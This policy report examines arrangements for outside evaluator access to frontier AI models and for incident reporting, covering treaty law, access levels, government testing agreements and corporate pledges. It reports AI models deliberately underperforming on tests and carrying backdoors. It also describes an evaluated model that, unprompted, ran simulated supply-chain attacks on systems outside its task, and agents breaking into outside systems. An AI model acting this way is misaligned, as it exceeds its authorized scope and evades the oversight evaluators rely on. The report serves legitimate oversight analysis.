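# Interim non-binding arrangements for evaluator access to frontier AI models and for sharing incident information

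## What interim arrangements are, and what they would have to govern in AI

An interim arrangement is a commitment or agreement that serves until a permanent one replaces it. Governments have used such arrangements in nuclear inspection, disease control, aviation and trade, usually because a problem arose before a treaty could be agreed. In artificial intelligence, they matter for the testing of frontier models by people outside the companies that train them, and for the sharing of information after an incident. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm or acted outside its authorized limits.

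The companies that train frontier models ("developers" below) hold nearly everything an outsider would need to judge them, including the models, internal test results and logs of what went wrong. A third-party evaluator (a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices) gets access on the developer's terms unless a law gives it a right to access. Governments that want to learn of an incident often depend on the developer in the same way. Most of the terms now in use come from pledges, contracts and political declarations that no parliament has approved.

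### The legal forms

The weakest form is the company pledge. A developer announces what it will do and can change the pledge later. Outsiders can complain, but the pledge gives them no rights.

The next arrangement is a contract, in which the developer and the evaluator agree on which model the evaluator will test, for how long, and what it may reveal afterwards. A court can enforce those terms, but only between the two parties. A confidentiality clause that stops the evaluator from disclosing its findings can be as enforceable as the developer's commitments to openness.

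In a political declaration, governments jointly state what they intend to do without creating a legal duty. A contract is easier to enforce in court, but a declaration usually ranks above it because states stand behind it and answer to one another for it. The line between non-binding agreements and treaties is also unclear. The legal research centre ICLRC notes that the International Court of Justice had to consider the difference in a territorial dispute between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea, and that the UN's International Law Commission took up the subject of non-binding agreements in 2023.

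Provisional application, in which states apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, ranks above the declaration. A treaty in force ranks highest. It takes effect once enough states have ratified it, meaning that they have formally accepted it as binding, often after a vote in parliament.

"Unratified" and "non-binding" mean different things, though people often confuse them. A state may owe a legal duty under a treaty it has not ratified if it agreed to apply the treaty provisionally. A pledge or declaration creates no such duty, however many governments or companies sign it.

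### Provisional application under Article 25

The rule comes from Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how treaties work. States apply a treaty provisionally if the treaty provides for it or if the negotiating states have agreed to it in some other way. Unless they have arranged otherwise, a state ends its provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The article leaves a good deal open, including what legal effect provisional application has.

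The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* (2021) gives the fullest account of the legal effect of provisional application. The Commission is a UN body of jurists that sets out and develops international law. Its guide is not itself binding, and the UN General Assembly only took note of it in December 2021, but it generally describes existing law. According to the guide, provisional application creates a legally binding obligation to apply the treaty, or the relevant part of it, unless the parties agree otherwise. A state that breaches this obligation incurs international responsibility. Under the guide, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse non-performance, but states may write domestic limits into the agreement, as the states that negotiated the Energy Charter Treaty did.

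In practice, provisional application differs from a treaty in force mainly in how quickly a state can leave. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause but withdrawal is still possible, the Vienna Convention sets a notice period. The Commission considered applying that rule to provisional application but declined, citing the flexibility of Article 25 and limited state practice. A state can therefore leave almost as soon as it notifies the other parties, unless they have agreed on a notice period. Acts carried out before the state leaves keep their legal standing, so findings that inspectors lawfully made under a provisional regime would presumably remain valid after the inspected state left.

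Provisional application has several features that suit arrangements involving inspection. States can apply only part of a treaty, which, the Commission points out, lets a monitoring body start work before the rest takes effect. They can also fix the duration. In 1996, the parties to the treaty on conventional armed forces in Europe agreed on a further document, parts of which would apply provisionally from 31 May to 15 December of that year. A single state can even begin provisional application by declaration. Syria declared in 2013 that it would provisionally apply the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention has no clause on provisional application, but neither the other parties nor the convention's organization objected. The Commission would now require the other states to expressly accept such a declaration.

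Not every government can apply a treaty provisionally. In statements on state practice that the United Nations collected, Brazil explains that its constitution generally requires parliamentary approval for binding treaties, so it ratified the Vienna Convention with a reservation to Article 25. Austria waits for its parliament before it applies a treaty provisionally. Belarus, by contrast, has done so more than 200 times. Australia generally avoids provisional application, with exceptions such as air services agreements. Where speed matters, it may instead exchange a non-binding political undertaking with its treaty partner to apply the treaty's provisions in the meantime, because a binding commitment would pre-empt its parliament.

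### What evaluator access consists of

An evaluator's "access" can include model versions, internal records, staff, time, and the right to publish, so two arrangements that both promise "access for independent testing" can differ greatly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to make access measurable in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separated access to the model, information about the model, and the time allowed, then combined these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They matched the levels to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

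| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Queries and outputs, including versions saved during training, a version without refusal training, the model's written reasoning, and the option to switch safety filters off; mostly summary information; at least 20 business days | Whether obvious vulnerabilities exist; basic assurance and no more |
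| AL2, "grey-box" | All of AL1, plus further training of the model on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, the probabilities behind each output, and the filters' responses; a detailed account of the developer's own test methods; at least 20 business days | A more reliable upper bound on dangerous capabilities; how well safeguards stand up to targeted attack |
| AL3, "white-box" | All of AL2, plus full access to the model's internal computations and its filters; full internal test reports and transcripts; more than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate of risk, including capabilities that ordinary testing misses; whether the developer's reported results are correct |

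The access levels differ mainly in how much an evaluator can conclude from finding nothing dangerous. An evaluator with AL1 access who gets a model to produce a working attack plan has shown that the capability exists, but one who fails has shown much less, because no one can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 tries, an evaluator who tries 1,000 times still has about a 99 per cent chance of never seeing it. AL2 provides output probabilities, so an evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear, by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to its successive fragments. This works only for answers the evaluator thinks to check, which is one reason further training also matters, since it can bring out behaviour that ordinary prompting does not.

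White-box access (AL3) would go further still by letting evaluators read a model's internal states, which gives them some chance of catching sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator who had piloted such access on a closed model, so the case for it rests on experiments with models whose weights anyone can download.

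Practice fell short even of AL1, the lowest access level, in at least one respect. AL1 gives evaluators 20 business days, but the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025. (The paper is not quite consistent here, since it also describes AL1 evaluators' time as minimal.) Evaluators who don't have time to design new tests or rerun failed ones get little use out of extra documents. More information does not make up for shallow model access either. Some flaws, such as a hidden backdoor, are very hard to find without deeper access to the model, even with the full training data.

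Developers have reasons to limit access. Output probabilities can help a competitor work out a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who trains away a model's refusals is left with a dangerous model and a record of how to make one, and an evaluator who works for several developers may carry know-how between them. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, non-disclosure agreements and similar safeguards can deal with most of these concerns, and they call AL2 "clearly within reach". But they worked from public information, and a developer may know of drawbacks it has never published. Their scheme also leaves out interviews with staff and the right to publish, both of which matter a great deal in any negotiation over access. An embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside the developer and see some or all of what its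 employees see, does not fit neatly on the scale.

### What happens after an incident

Incident handling has four stages, and an arrangement can cover one of them well while leaving the others blank.

Incidents must be detected before information about them can be shared, and AI incidents are detected largely by private parties. Foreign instruments can detect a radioactive cloud when it crosses a border, but an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment leaves traces mostly in the logs of its developer and of whatever system it entered. If neither party checks its logs, or if one checks and misreads them, no government will know. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm or a breach of limits but did not, are even harder to detect because no victim comes forward.

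Notification requires someone to decide which events must be reported, to whom, and how soon. Early reports often get details wrong, so a workable system asks for a brief notice quickly and a fuller account later. The party with the most to report also risks lawsuits, regulatory action and embarrassment by reporting, and a pledge does not remove those risks.

Investigators try to establish why the event happened. They need intact logs, the exact version of the model, and usually permission to rerun the scenario, which is a matter of evaluator access. A developer can satisfy the wording of many promises by notifying promptly and then investigating itself. Some groundwork can be done before any accident. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, for example, even minimal disclosure about safeguards includes a list of the types of incident the developer tracks.

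Sharing incident information more widely lets other developers, other governments and the public learn from it. But an account detailed enough to help a second company fix the same fault may also help an attacker exploit it. The usual compromise is to produce a detailed version for a restricted group and a version without the sensitive details for everyone else. The parties then have to agree on who belongs in the restricted group.

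### Why governments choose informal agreements, and what enforcement adds

States sometimes choose informal agreements even when they could get formal ones. Charles Lipson's *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) gives four motives: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to skip ratification, to keep the terms easy to revise, and to conclude quickly. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) treats the difference between hard and soft law as one of degree. Law is hard when its obligations are binding, its wording is precise and a third party has authority to interpret and apply it, and it softens as any of these weakens. Softer law is easier to negotiate, intrudes less on sovereignty and leaves room to learn when nobody is sure how a problem will develop, but the commitments it contains are less credible.

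Frontier AI fits this account fairly well, since any rule that names a particular test or capability may be out of date within a year. But the theory was built for states and applies to companies only by analogy. It also explains only why governments choose non-binding arrangements, not whether those arrangements work.

The broadest evidence on that second matter is discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 quantitative studies of treaties and pooled 82 of them statistically. Only trade and finance treaties stood out as achieving what their drafters intended. Enforcement was the only feature negotiators can choose that had the potential to make treaties in other fields more effective. YFile, the news site of York University in Toronto, gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies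 as examples of such enforcement. Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders says that mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no association with greater effectiveness.

If that finding carries over to AI, it is bad news, because evaluator access and incident reporting are almost by definition forms of transparency and oversight. There are two reasons to think it may not carry over fully. States tend to accept sanctions in treaties they already mean to keep, so some of the apparent effect of enforcement may come from the states' existing intentions. The reviewers also asked whether treaties changed final outcomes in fields such as human rights and the environment. Whether inspectors got access is a more modest test, and an arrangement could pass it without reducing the risk. Still, if binding treaties without enforcement have mostly disappointed, a pledge without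 enforcement starts from a weaker position, and its supporters bear the burden of proof.

### Which formal AI regimes exist

Some binding rules on AI exist. The EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models in a special risk category when developers train them with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the usual measure of computing effort. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, produced a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2024, a treaty that requires five ratifications to enter into force. In force or not, it does little for the problem at hand, because it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and gives outside evaluators no right to enter a developer's premises or test its models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the convention alongside the OECD's principles, UNESCO's recommendation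 and the G7's Hiroshima process, and reports a common complaint among researchers that many of these initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

A treaty on frontier models is still a proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concede that the political will for their plan does not yet exist. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, had to assume that states are willing to negotiate and that the signatories would be the NATO members and China. Neither paper mentions governments drafting a treaty. Without a treaty to apply, states cannot use provisional application, the only interim form described above that legally binds them. That leaves pledges, contracts, declarations and domestic law.

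The plan by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shows what a full regime would involve. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, which by their figures took about four times as many operations. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing AI chips, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The plan also includes challenge inspections, interviews with researchers, restrictions on research itself, and sanctions for those who refuse.

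Few governments would sign that now, and many people who want more outside scrutiny would not want it either, since its purpose is to halt progress toward superintelligence. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty more closely related to evaluator access, with mandatory audits of models, information security and company governance, under a network of government AI safety institutes that could pause development. Both plans specify who inspects, what they can inspect, and what happens after a refusal, which a pledge usually leaves open.

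### Five questions for any interim arrangement

1. Who may look, or must be told? An arrangement may name a government institute, a private evaluator, a rival company or nobody in particular. For incidents the order matters as well as the list, because a regulator who hears a month after a business partner has lost most of the use of the information.

2. Who decides the scope? The model version, the depth of access, the number of days and the definition of an incident determine what anyone can find. If the developer sets all of these, an evaluator can do honest work and still miss what matters.

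3. What does refusal cost? Under a treaty with enforcement it may cost money or membership. Where no enforcement exists, Finke expects the main reason to comply to be reputation, which is worth more to a state or company that others can afford to stop dealing with.

4. Who may publish? An evaluator whose findings go only to the developer can improve a product. To inform anyone else, it needs either a right to publish or a recipient with the power to act.

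5. How does the arrangement end? It may harden into law, expire on a date, or stop when one side loses interest. Finke looked at eight arms-control and environmental regimes and found that none sets criteria for ending the treaty as a whole; the texts deal mainly with one state's departure. For an AI agreement he recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and the remaining parties would need the time to respond.

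## Testing agreements between AI companies and government institutes

In July 2023, seven US developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more companies had joined by the following summer. The commitments included the first widely signed promise of outside testing, but they let the companies choose the testers and gave no government the right to test models. The companies agreed to red-team new models before release, which means having people inside and outside the company attack them. Other commitments covered protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, labeling AI-generated content, and reporting publicly on what models can do.

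Britain pushed for governments to test AI models, and in November 2023 it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI. A smaller group of governments, without China, also agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before and after release. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute around the same time. Both institutes relied on companies to give access voluntarily, and companies were slow to do so. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the British institute some form of access before a release.

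At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define the level of risk they would not accept, to hold a model back if they could not keep its risk below that level, and to publish their methods before a summit in Paris in February 2025. The text is weak on outside testing. A signatory has to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models, so a company could meet this commitment by disclosing that it involved none.

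The US institute went further in August 2024, when it signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after public release. The two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published a report on each before the end of the year. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency and did not include every frontier developer.

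In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The voluntary agreements remained in place. That year the British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

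### How well companies kept the early pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023 to score all 16 signatories on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

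These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets a zero, while one that describes a mediocre practice at length scores higher than it should. Some signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, also have little to do with frontier models, which probably lowers the average. Even so, a promise that outsiders cannot check is of little use to them, even if the company is keeping it.

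In August 2025, some 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments on transparency and outside involvement. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March as an "experimental" model without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's safety tests. It published a short card about three weeks later.

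Google had told TechCrunch in April that it had not published a model card because the release was experimental. In reply to the letter, it told Time that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, some by the UK institute and other third parties. That answer could be true even if the outside testing took place after the release. The critics' complaint about timing was fair, since millions of people could use the "experimental" model while its safety documentation was missing. It is harder to settle whether Google broke its commitments, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing information about an individual model and names nobody to judge a breach.

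### What the institutes receive

Companies have given the institutes deeper access than the pledges required. OpenAI described some of it in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). To test the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the UK institute received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without refusal training, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors for dangerous requests. OpenAI also turned off some safeguards so that testers could attack the others one at a time. The UK team submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. CAISI, working separately, found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the systems the agent could reach, and OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. This account is OpenAI's own, and the company had every reason to present the work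 as a success, but the faults it admits to were real.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which widened the US government's access to frontier models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre evaluates models before release and can continue afterwards. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other parts of government can take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

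Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. It described the five companies as every major US frontier lab, though that leaves out Meta. NIST later took down its announcement of the May agreements, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

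The May announcement does not specify how many days CAISI gets to test a model, so a review could be as short as the one AISI was limited to for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The two institutes have diverged most on publication. AISI still publishes results on named, current models. CAISI stopped making its reports public in 2026, and Congress began asking why in August, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. CAISI may be testing as much as before, but the public cannot verify that its 40-odd evaluations took place or what they found.

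### A British test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an example of a voluntary arrangement that worked. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested the model before its release. OpenAI switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block requests for help with hacking, so the testers could see how the model behaved without them.

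*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, compromising software that other systems relied on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside the scope of its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs. The attacks were simulated and harmed no real systems, but the same behaviour outside a simulation would have counted as an incident.

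For this result, AISI needed access to the model with its filters off and to Sol for comparison. With the filters on, AISI could have mistaken a blocked attack for good behaviour by the model. Without comparable tests of Sol, it would have had no baseline for the 29.2 per cent rate, which was more than four times Sol's. The figures do not measure the risk to ordinary customers, who would use the model with its filters on, and a simulated network may lack features that would stop an attack in the real world.

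AISI, which can warn a developer but cannot stop a release, published its report on 28 September, after OpenAI had released Astra. OpenAI could use the findings earlier, but outside users and other governments' regulators had no public report to rely on when they first had to decide what to do about the model.

### What Executive Order 14409 changed

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave US government testing a more formal structure without making it compulsory. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify.

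A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. Under the order, this early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure. The order also states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licenses or permits for new models.

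The 30 days are a maximum and include about 21 working days. The longest review under the order would therefore last about as long as the minimum that Charnock and colleagues set for their lowest level of access. An earlier, unsigned draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The bigger change was who runs the process. Under the earlier agreements, CAISI, a civilian technical body, dealt with the companies and tested for biological and chemical risks as well as cyber ones. The order covers only cyber capabilities and gives the decisive judgement to an intelligence agency, in consultation with NIST. It does not name CAISI. The earlier agreements continued alongside the order, so developers have two government channels, and the order does not explain how they relate.

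The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. It also notes that the order provides no new funding, and that a government store of sensitive model details would attract attackers. Companies that take part may face awkward questions about architecture and training data. Congress could replace the voluntary scheme with required testing, and one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.

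CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalized the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. A classified benchmark is easy to defend, since developers could train models to score below a public threshold and attackers could learn from the test material. The case for withholding the procedural rules is weaker, because outsiders who can't read them cannot tell how long reviews last in practice or what happens when the government and a developer disagree.

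Mingyan Liu makes a related criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She also notes that the order gives no criteria for "trusted partners", although that status brings early access to the most capable models. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors and that NIST publish criteria for partners. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

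These centres would suit the work in some respects, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. They are less independent of the government. Liu recommends them partly because they already work with the agencies whose judgements they would check, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them. The proposal would probably catch technical errors better than it would resist political pressure. The scheme would also remain voluntary, so a developer could still refuse an assessment.

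### The June 2026 suspension and foreign evaluators

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a binding export control directive to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that the stated concern was a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that the government and the company disagreed about the flaw.

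Fortune (2026) reported that the directive applied to foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), it also covered citizens of allied countries. Anthropic could not easily sort users by nationality, so it suspended access for all customers.

On that wording, the directive covered foreign evaluators, including British citizens at AISI, and the published accounts mention no exemption for safety testing. They do not mention AISI losing access either, so it is unclear whether the suspension interrupted a test. AISI may have finished its pre-release work before the directive arrived. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes a later model as the first that Anthropic had withheld from AISI before release, which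 would mean that AISI had access to Mythos 5 by its launch in early June. That inference is weak because the article dates AISI's access to Mythos 5 to April and seems to confuse Mythos 5 with the earlier Mythos Preview.

The US government eased the ban after two weeks, but at first only for some "trusted" American firms, which did not help foreign evaluators, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). AISI later published findings on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, so it had access to the model at some point. Still, the episode showed that the US government can forbid an American company from honouring its agreement with AISI, and no contract between the two can prevent this.

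### American testers first

Another restriction followed in September, this time by request. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. De Zoete told MPs that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that, according to a senior official, the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

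The request concerned models launched on 22 September, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Neither company had confirmed the report to ITPro by publication. AISI's early test of Astra shows that Britain can still test models before launch under an American-first policy if US testers finish in time. But if US testing takes up the last days before a launch, AISI gets the model when everyone else does. Because AISI's main advantage is seeing models early, a delay of a week or two can have much the same effect as a refusal.

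De Zoete played down the damage, saying that AISI's relationships still let it test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry, and that it spoke daily with companies including Anthropic. He may be right about the overall picture, but others decide model by model whether to grant that access, and Britain had no legal remedy when Anthropic left it out.

### Budgets and independence

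The United States has the stronger claim on the models but spends far less than Britain on its specialist testers. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to the Associated Press report in La Nación. That ratio implies roughly $80 million for AISI. The comparison somewhat understates American capacity, because the NSA and other agencies can contribute staff and computing power from their own budgets. But those agencies do not normally publish their findings, so people outside government benefit little from their help.

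Besides its money problems, the centre has no permanent basis in law. In April 2026 the administration pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST became acting director. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

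Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or withhold findings to suit the industry. Others think that a small agency may gain influence, and perhaps funding, by working closer to the president. Both could happen. Greater influence would be useful if it helped the centre persuade a reluctant developer to hand over a model or fix a fault. But the centre's reports are no longer public, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if the White House changed one.

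## The White House Accord and evaluators inside the companies

The testing agreements with governments mostly cover models shortly before release. In September 2026, American AI companies made two promises about earlier work inside the companies. Six of them signed a one-page accord with President Trump on internal controls and audits, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work in their companies with access like an employee's.

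### The Accord, clause by clause

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the executives who signed it with Trump on 29 September: Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Their companies differ slightly from those whose models CAISI tests. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Accord, and Meta signed but does not appear among CAISI's partners. Nvidia, another signatory, mainly makes chips.

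The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four clauses. Each company first agrees to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developer intends). The monitoring must cover "areas like" cyber, biological and chemical threats, and the company must keep its models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. The commitment is broader than Executive Order 14409, which deals only with hacking ability, and it applies during training as well as after release. That summer's incidents, especially the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, probably prompted the wording about unintended access.

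Each company must also "empower" an internal team to check that the controls work and make sure problems get fixed. "Empower" suggests some authority over other departments, but the clause gives the team no rank, budget or power to stop a training run.

The auditor clause matters most to outsiders. Each company agrees to work with an independent external "auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. The clause would be satisfied by either an accounting firm, which can confirm that a company follows its own procedures, or a technical evaluator, who tries to find the failures those procedures miss. Because the company writes the procedures, it could set a low standard and pass its audit by meeting it.

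Finally, an independent committee of each company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside assessors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find. Evaluators therefore report to at least one body that can order a change. The companies also promise to meet to set standards and best practices, and they accept that it may later make sense to turn the four steps into law.

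Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. The four clauses do not guarantee evaluators a minimum amount of access or time, or a right to publish. Companies do not have to tell the government or the public about incidents, and they face no penalty for skipping a step. In one respect the clauses are weaker than the 2023 White House pledges, whose signatories promised to report publicly on what their models could do. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the document as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and also called the approach corporate "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

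### The deadlines announced in December

The four clauses carry no dates. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set some, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement. (The statement lists SpaceX where the Accord had xAI.)

| Deadline | Step | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "agreed to" |
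| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing the internal controls | "agreed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | "committed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord | "will aim to" |

The weakest wording applies to the board meeting. This is a loss because the committee is the only body in the Accord that hears from the external auditor and can make managers act on the findings. If a company misses its January target, its auditor may have nobody with authority to report to.

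The deadlines are also in an odd order. Companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need minimum standards, so an auditor who starts on time will at first have little to audit against. Auditors could use the month to help write the standards, but they would then be checking their own work. For the controls themselves, companies only have to announce a process by the end of December.

All of this comes from the White House's account of a meeting, so a company could later dispute what it agreed to. The first official assessment may come from the Super Intelligence Force, a federal coordinating body that Trump announced on 4 October. Crowell & Moring say that it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the last deadline. However, the force has no stated duty to check whether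 the companies met the deadlines.

### The pledge to let evaluators in

The promise about evaluators came first, on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay argued that developers should improve their models more slowly. It also called for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, assess the alignment of its models and report incidents. Amodei said that Anthropic would give evaluators this access whether or not others followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would give it too.

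This went further than the Accord, under which an auditor examines a company's controls and the company can decide what the auditor needs to see for that purpose. Someone with an employee's access can also come across things that nobody thought to show them. The phrase is imprecise, though, because a new sales recruit and a senior safety researcher are both employees but see very different things.

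### METR's earlier reports and pilots

Developers had some experience to build on, most of it with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress.

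METR wrote a private report for each participant. The participants then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, including its conclusions. This is a sensible way to combine secrecy with editorial independence, but readers find a conclusion harder to check when the fact behind it is missing. Companies also have an obvious reason to release flattering facts more readily than embarrassing ones.

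METR also assessed whole companies, on a schedule it intended to repeat, so its deadline did not depend on a product launch. Evaluators who see a model in the last week before its release have to work to the launch date.

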